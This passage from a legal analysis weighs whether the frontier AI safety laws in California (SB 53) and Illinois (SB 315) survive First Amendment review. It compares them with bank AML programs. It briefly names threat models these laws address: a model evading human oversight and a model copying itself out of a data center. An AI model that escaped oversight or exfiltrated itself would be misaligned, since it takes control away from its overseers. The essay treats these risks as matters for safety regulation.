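Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists ten topics the framework must cover. They include how the company decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects unreleased model weights from theft. The framework must also address risks from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

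The statute lets the developer decide most of what its framework contains. It does not name a test that a model must pass or a level of danger at which the company must stop. A company that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million, so a cautious lawyer might advise it to promise as little as possible. Publication gives the company some reason to promise more, because customers and journalists can compare its promises with those of other companies.

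A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification for the change.

Developers must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified one. Smaller frontier developers must report facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must describe the kind of material they removed, explain why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

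New York's legislature originally called its version of this document a "safety and security protocol." All three states' laws have used the same core template since the 2026 amendments, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

Illinois added an audit requirement with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Most of the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but according to Wilson Sonsini, the framework and audit duties take effect later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* gives January 1, 2028 as the start date for audits, which apply to developers with more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only the state attorney general can enforce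 the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* also mentions rules on auditors' access and on keeping and publishing the results.

California took a softer approach to outside checks in two bills that Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026. SB 813 concerns "independent verification organizations", private bodies with expertise in assessing AI risks. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to take steps toward selecting and regulating them, and it must convene working groups to help identify standards. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the framework voluntary. CIO Dive reports that the other bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry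 of AI auditors with standards for their independence.

An early draft of SB 813 gave developers an incentive to take part. If a certified model injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The legislature's digest of the enacted version does not mention this presumption.

### How the duties compare with a bank's program

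The table uses the six usual parts of a bank's AML program. SB 53 supplies the AI duties except where the table names Illinois.

| Part of a bank's program | Closest duty on AI developers | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk | The developer studies its own product, and must publish a summary |
| Internal controls | Reduce the risks found, secure model weights, respond to incidents | The developer designs the controls, and no examiner reviews them |
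| Compliance officer | Set up internal governance practices | No named officer |
| Staff training | None stated | – |
| Independent testing | Annual outside audit (Illinois) | A bank may use its own staff if they do not run the program |
| Customer due diligence | None | – |
| *No counterpart* | Publish the framework, and a reason for each material change | – |
| *No counterpart* | Publish a transparency report with each new model | – |
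| *No counterpart* | Publish audit results (Illinois) | – |
| *No counterpart* | Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | – |

Banks keep their programs private partly because a money launderer could use a description of the monitoring rules to evade them. AI developers have a similar concern about hackers, which the redaction clause is meant to address. But publication also helps reveal violations, which federal examiners do in banking. California does not regularly send anyone to check whether a developer follows its framework, so the public, competitors and the developer's own employees have to notice when it doesn't.

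The audit under Illinois SB 315 partly fills the role that a government examiner plays for a bank. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts the audit with earlier laws, which relied on documents that developers wrote about themselves. But an auditor whom the developer hires and pays is less independent than a government examiner, who can also order a bank to make changes.

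### The argument that a program is conduct

A state could defend these laws with the best argument for AML program requirements, that they mostly regulate conduct. Testing a model for dangerous abilities, limiting who can copy its weights and putting someone in charge of safety are all conduct, even if a company has to write some things down to comply.

Older cases support this argument well. In *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), the Supreme Court held that a state could stop union members from picketing to pressure a company into an illegal trade restraint. It reasoned that illegal conduct does not gain constitutional protection merely because people carry it out partly through words. The Court relied on *Giboney* in *Rumsfeld v. Forum for Academic and Institutional Rights*, where the incidental speech consisted of emails and notices that law schools sent for military recruiters.

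However, the argument covers only part of SB 53. Limiting access to model weights is conduct, even if the company logs each login. But publishing a framework on a website is speech, and the statute requires publication for its own sake, so that people will read the framework.

SB 53 makes this problem worse by leaving most of the choices to the developer. The law mainly requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each topic and then to do what it described. If California had required specific tests and security measures, a short written record would plainly have been incidental to them. SB 53's flexibility makes it easier to comply with, but also makes the document a larger part of what the state regulates. The disclosure law that some developers prefer might therefore be easier to challenge than a list of mandatory controls.

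The Ninth Circuit, whose rulings bind federal trial courts in California, does not automatically accept a state's claim that a law regulates conduct rather than speech. *Ninth Circuit Keeps California's "Captive Audience" Meeting Ban on Hold*, in The National Law Review, summarizes a 2026 case about a California law that barred employers from punishing workers who skipped meetings about the employer's religious or political views. The court rejected California's argument that the law regulated conduct, because the law applied only when an employer expressed an opinion on those subjects, and the court therefore applied strict scrutiny. The duties in SB 53 depend on a developer's computing power and revenue, not on its opinions. That difference helps California, but it does not settle whether the state may dictate what the resulting document must discuss.

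### *NetChoice* and compelled opinions

*NetChoice v. Bonta* is the main precedent against mandatory risk assessments. In that case, the Ninth Circuit ruled on California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, which required businesses to assess harm to children online and to prepare a timed plan to reduce or eliminate the risks before offering a new service.

In form, this closely resembles an AML program, because the business assesses a risk, designs controls and keeps a document for the government to inspect. The court nonetheless applied strict scrutiny because the law compelled opinions about content and pressured companies to remove it. The court thought California had less restrictive options, such as encouraging voluntary content filters or educating parents.

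A developer could make the same argument about SB 53. The law requires it to assess whether its model could cause a catastrophe, decide how to respond and publish a summary. A company that thinks these fears are exaggerated might say the state is forcing it to debate AI risk on its opponents' terms.

But the court said that a law requiring businesses to measure and report some other kinds of risk might be acceptable. The problem with the children's law was that the risk it covered was exposure to speech the state disfavored. SB 53 covers risks of mass casualties and large property losses. The danger of a model copying itself out of a data center, for example, doesn't depend on whether anyone approves of the views in its output.

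SB 53 covers expert-level help with weapons, which a model gives in words, but the state is worried about someone building the weapon, whereas the children's law treated reading the content as the harm. A court should therefore be able to uphold an AI assessment duty without disagreeing with *NetChoice*. That would be harder if a legislature added misinformation, offensive content or political bias to the list of risks.

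### *Zauderer*, *NIFLA* and the duty to publish

*First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three levels of scrutiny that courts apply to compelled business speech. Strict scrutiny is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. Judges normally apply intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, which is roughly speech that concerns a sale or gives buyers information about one. Under that test, the state must show that the law directly advances a substantial interest and is not more extensive than necessary. The *Zauderer* test, which covers factual and uncontroversial disclosures, is the easiest for the state to meet.

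Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, but he did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court let Ohio require that disclosure because it was reasonably related to preventing deception and imposed no undue burden.

*National Institute of Family and Life Advocates v. Becerra* (*NIFLA*) narrowed this rule in 2018. California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice was about the state's services rather than the clinic's own, and because abortion is a controversial subject. The majority said it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible", or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products.

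Lower courts have had trouble deciding how much disagreement makes a disclosure controversial. In 2019, the Ninth Circuit upheld a city's requirement that shops warn buyers about cell phone radiation. It has since rejected mandatory warnings about cancer risks from the weedkiller glyphosate and from acrylamide, a chemical in some cooked foods, because scientists disagreed about those risks.

Researchers disagree about catastrophic AI risk at least as much as they do about glyphosate, so a standard warning label on every frontier model would be hard to defend after the glyphosate case. SB 53 does not prescribe a warning, so a company that found little risk can publish that conclusion. This makes the law easier to defend under the First Amendment than a compelled warning, although a recent ruling on climate reports suggests that letting companies use their own words may not be enough.

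### xAI's challenge to the training-data law

The leading case on AI transparency concerns AB 2013, a separate California law that took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including where the data came from, roughly how much there was, and whether it contained copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic data.

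Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court in Los Angeles. In its motion for a preliminary injunction, xAI argued that the law was unconstitutionally vague on its face. It also argued that, as applied to xAI, the law compelled speech and took its property without compensation.

Judge Jesus Bernal denied the motion on March 4, 2026. He found that the summaries were probably commercial speech because they gave the public information it could use to choose between models (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). xAI argued that California's real aim was to eliminate bias in training data. Bernal answered that the comments about bias came from a supporter of the bill, and that the statute did not require developers to discuss bias or change their models' outputs.

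California did not win on every point. Bernal seemed inclined to call the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, but he noted that the Supreme Court had rarely applied *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, and said it was too early to tell whether the law required more disclosure than necessary. MLex (2026) reports that he thought xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning, but not the likelihood that a preliminary injunction requires.

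California told the Ninth Circuit that the law served an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. Outside groups supported the state. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that disclosure laws can break large technology companies' monopoly on information about how their systems work.

The judges heard argument on November 18. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they seemed skeptical of xAI's position and brought up recent rulings that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. The court had apparently not ruled by the end of November. Judges' questions don't reliably predict their votes, and even after a clear win for California, the trial court would still have to make the final decision on whether AB 2013 is constitutional.

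Such a win would help most in defending SB 53's plainest requirements, such as disclosing a model's release date and intended uses. It would help less with the risk summaries because a risk assessment, unlike a list of data sources, involves a prediction as well as a description of what the company has already done.

### What the climate ruling adds

The Ninth Circuit addressed that distinction in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, nine days before the xAI argument. Business groups had challenged two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with over $1 billion in annual revenue to report their greenhouse gas emissions, and SB 261 requires companies with over $500 million to publish reports on their climate-related financial risks.

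The court allowed California to use SB 253 to require companies to report emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It treated these figures as commercial speech because they are facts about the company that investors can use. It also credited studies that found emissions had fallen by about 7% to 8% where similar reporting was mandatory, according to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). But it found that California probably could not require companies to report emissions by suppliers, customers and other outsiders, because these were too far removed from the company's own business.

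All of SB 261 probably violated the First Amendment. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the law would have required companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and to say how climate change should affect their strategy. The court saw these as value-laden judgments on a political subject, made within a framework the state had prescribed.

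The SB 261 case is a bigger threat to SB 53's risk summaries than *NetChoice* is. SB 261 failed because it required predictions on a contested subject, even though it did not make companies judge anyone's speech and let them reach their own conclusions. A developer could argue that catastrophic AI risk is also contested and political, and even harder to predict.

California could reasonably answer that an AI developer reports on a product it built and can test, while a climate risk report deals with the weather, other people's lawsuits and future legislation. If a model solves 70% of a set of hacking problems, that result is a fact about the developer's own operations, much like a factory's emissions reading. The state's argument would be weaker if the developer had to estimate how likely the model's hacking skills were to cause a disaster in the next five years. SB 53's summaries will probably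 include both test results and estimates of this kind.

Evidence of SB 53's results could also matter, because even under intermediate scrutiny California would have to show that requiring developers to publish frameworks advances its interests. The law is less than a year old, and no study appears to have measured its effect on safety. California could instead cite its interest in informing the public, which is easier to prove.

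*Sanchez* may not settle the question, because it was a preliminary ruling by a divided panel. Judge Mark Bennett would have blocked all of SB 253. He reasoned that emissions data does not become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful, according to The National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws*. If that view prevailed, even factual AI reports would face strict scrutiny unless they were closely tied to a sale. The trial court must also decide whether the valid part of SB 253 can stand without the invalid part, although the statute includes a clause meant to ensure that it can.

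### Drafting the duties

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask companies for facts rather than judgments, tie disclosures to the product and its users, and avoid making companies adopt the government's view of a disputed issue. The examples below apply that advice to safety programs.

| Subject | Easier to defend | Harder to defend |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Run listed tests for weapons and hacking skills, and publish the scores | State whether the model is good for society |
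| Controls | Require two employees to approve any copy of the weights | Explain how the company will keep users from harmful ideas |
| Staff | Appoint a safety officer with power to delay a release | Publish a statement of the company's commitment to AI safety |
| Future risk | Publish what the tests found and what the company changed | Predict AI's effect on jobs, politics or the company's reputation |

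Most of SB 53 is closer to the middle column than to the right-hand one. A state could make such a law easier to defend in court by requiring developers to give the assessment to regulators and publish only the test results. Confidentiality would not remove the First Amendment claim, as *NetChoice* shows, but it would reduce the burden on the developer. But customers would not see a private report, so the state would find it harder to describe the assessment as commercial speech for their benefit.

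The Illinois audit raises a slightly different issue because a developer might have to publish an outsider's opinion that it broke the law. Hiring an auditor and giving her access to files is conduct, but publishing her findings is speech. Public companies have long had to publish their auditors' opinions on their accounts, which suggests that such a requirement is not inherently unconstitutional. But financial auditors apply detailed accounting standards, and an auditor who judged whether a developer took catastrophic risk seriously enough would be giving a much more personal opinion. Illinois could lower the constitutional risk by having auditors check compliance with specific duties and with promises in the developer's own framework.

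### Misleading statements about risk

SB 53 also bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about following their frameworks. It does not cover statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The ban is unremarkable when applied to advertising, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. A company that claims to have run a safety test it never ran has no good defense. The ban is more doubtful when applied to an executive's essay about the future of AI, which is not obviously commercial speech. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held that false statements do not lose all First Amendment protection just because they are false.

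The exception requires both good faith and reasonableness, so a sincere executive could break the law by being unreasonably optimistic. Courts could avoid this problem by reading "false or misleading" to cover claims of fact but not predictions. Courts might also want evidence that developers mislead people. In *Sanchez*, California said its climate laws would prevent misleading environmental claims, but the court found too little in the record to support that interest.

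### No charter and no deposit insurance

Unlike banks, frontier developers do not depend on the government for charters and deposit insurance. A developer might therefore raise the question the Court left open in 1974 about duties that rest on the commerce power alone.

That reservation should matter very little for the current AI laws, because states passed them. A state has general authority to protect health and safety and does not need the commerce power or a federal benefit to justify its laws. The reservation could matter more if Congress imposed a national program duty. Even then, the employers in *Darby* had to keep wage records without receiving any federal insurance, and casinos and jewelers must now run AML programs. Frontier models sold across the country are also well within Congress's power over commerce.

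Developers have less reason than banks to avoid antagonizing a regulator, and xAI sued over AB 2013 around the time it took effect. Courts are therefore likely to face First Amendment questions about AI safety programs that banks never raised about their own compliance programs.

People who compare AI developers to banks sometimes mean different things. New York put its AI office in its banking regulator, which suggests that legislators see some similarity in the oversight. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026), filed in the xAI case, lists financial services among the industries that must give consumers information. That comparison supports publication requirements, but it concerns consumer disclosures such as loan terms, not confidential AML programs. Judge Bennett's dissent in *Sanchez* weighs against the comparison, since he doubts that information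 becomes commercial speech merely because someone making a financial decision would want it.

### A product that generates text

A bank's controls affect how money moves, while a developer's controls may change a model's output, for example by making it refuse to answer questions about nerve agents. If that output counts as the developer's own speech, a duty to reduce dangerous capabilities could restrict that speech. The law is unsettled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida was not prepared, at an early stage of the case, to hold that a chatbot's output was speech.

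Many of SB 53's duties would survive either way, because protecting model weights from theft or watching for agents that evade oversight does not require the model to say anything different. To defend duties concerning weapons, the government could also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving foreign terrorist groups training and expert advice, even when the help consisted entirely of speech on lawful subjects. California's interest in preventing mass deaths is at least as strong, but *Holder* concerned people working with known terrorist groups, and most chatbot users have no such connection.

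This difference from banks would matter much more if a program law covered political content. Bernal's ruling on AB 2013 relied partly on the absence of any effort to steer outputs. A law that required developers to assess and correct a model's political slant could not be defended on that ground.

### Standards that are still developing

Banks and AI developers differ most on the vagueness objection, because developers have no equivalent of the examination manual that defeated California Pacific Bank's claim. The definition of catastrophic risk in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025) includes exact figures but also depends on words such as "foreseeable" and "materially". SB 53 also refers to "industry-consensus best practices" in a field where experts still disagree about how to test for some dangers.

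California has a good reply about the framework itself, because a developer is expected to follow rules that it wrote and can hardly complain that it had no notice of them. The statute requires a developer only to describe how it approaches industry standards, and does not penalize it for choosing the wrong one. A developer can also avoid ambiguity by writing a clearer framework, whereas California Pacific could not rewrite the federal banking rules.

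The reply is less convincing when an outsider has to decide whether the framework is good enough. SB 53 comes close to requiring this, since companies must describe how they review the "adequacy" of their safeguards. Illinois may come closer, depending on what its auditors have to check. If a developer passed one auditor's review and failed another's on the same facts, its vagueness claim would be much stronger than California Pacific's.

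Shared audit standards would help, and California's SB 813 working groups may produce some. But California's deadline for acting under that law is January 1, 2028, the day audits become mandatory for Illinois developers. Unless Illinois or the industry settles on standards sooner, the first auditors may have to work out for themselves what a competent audit involves.
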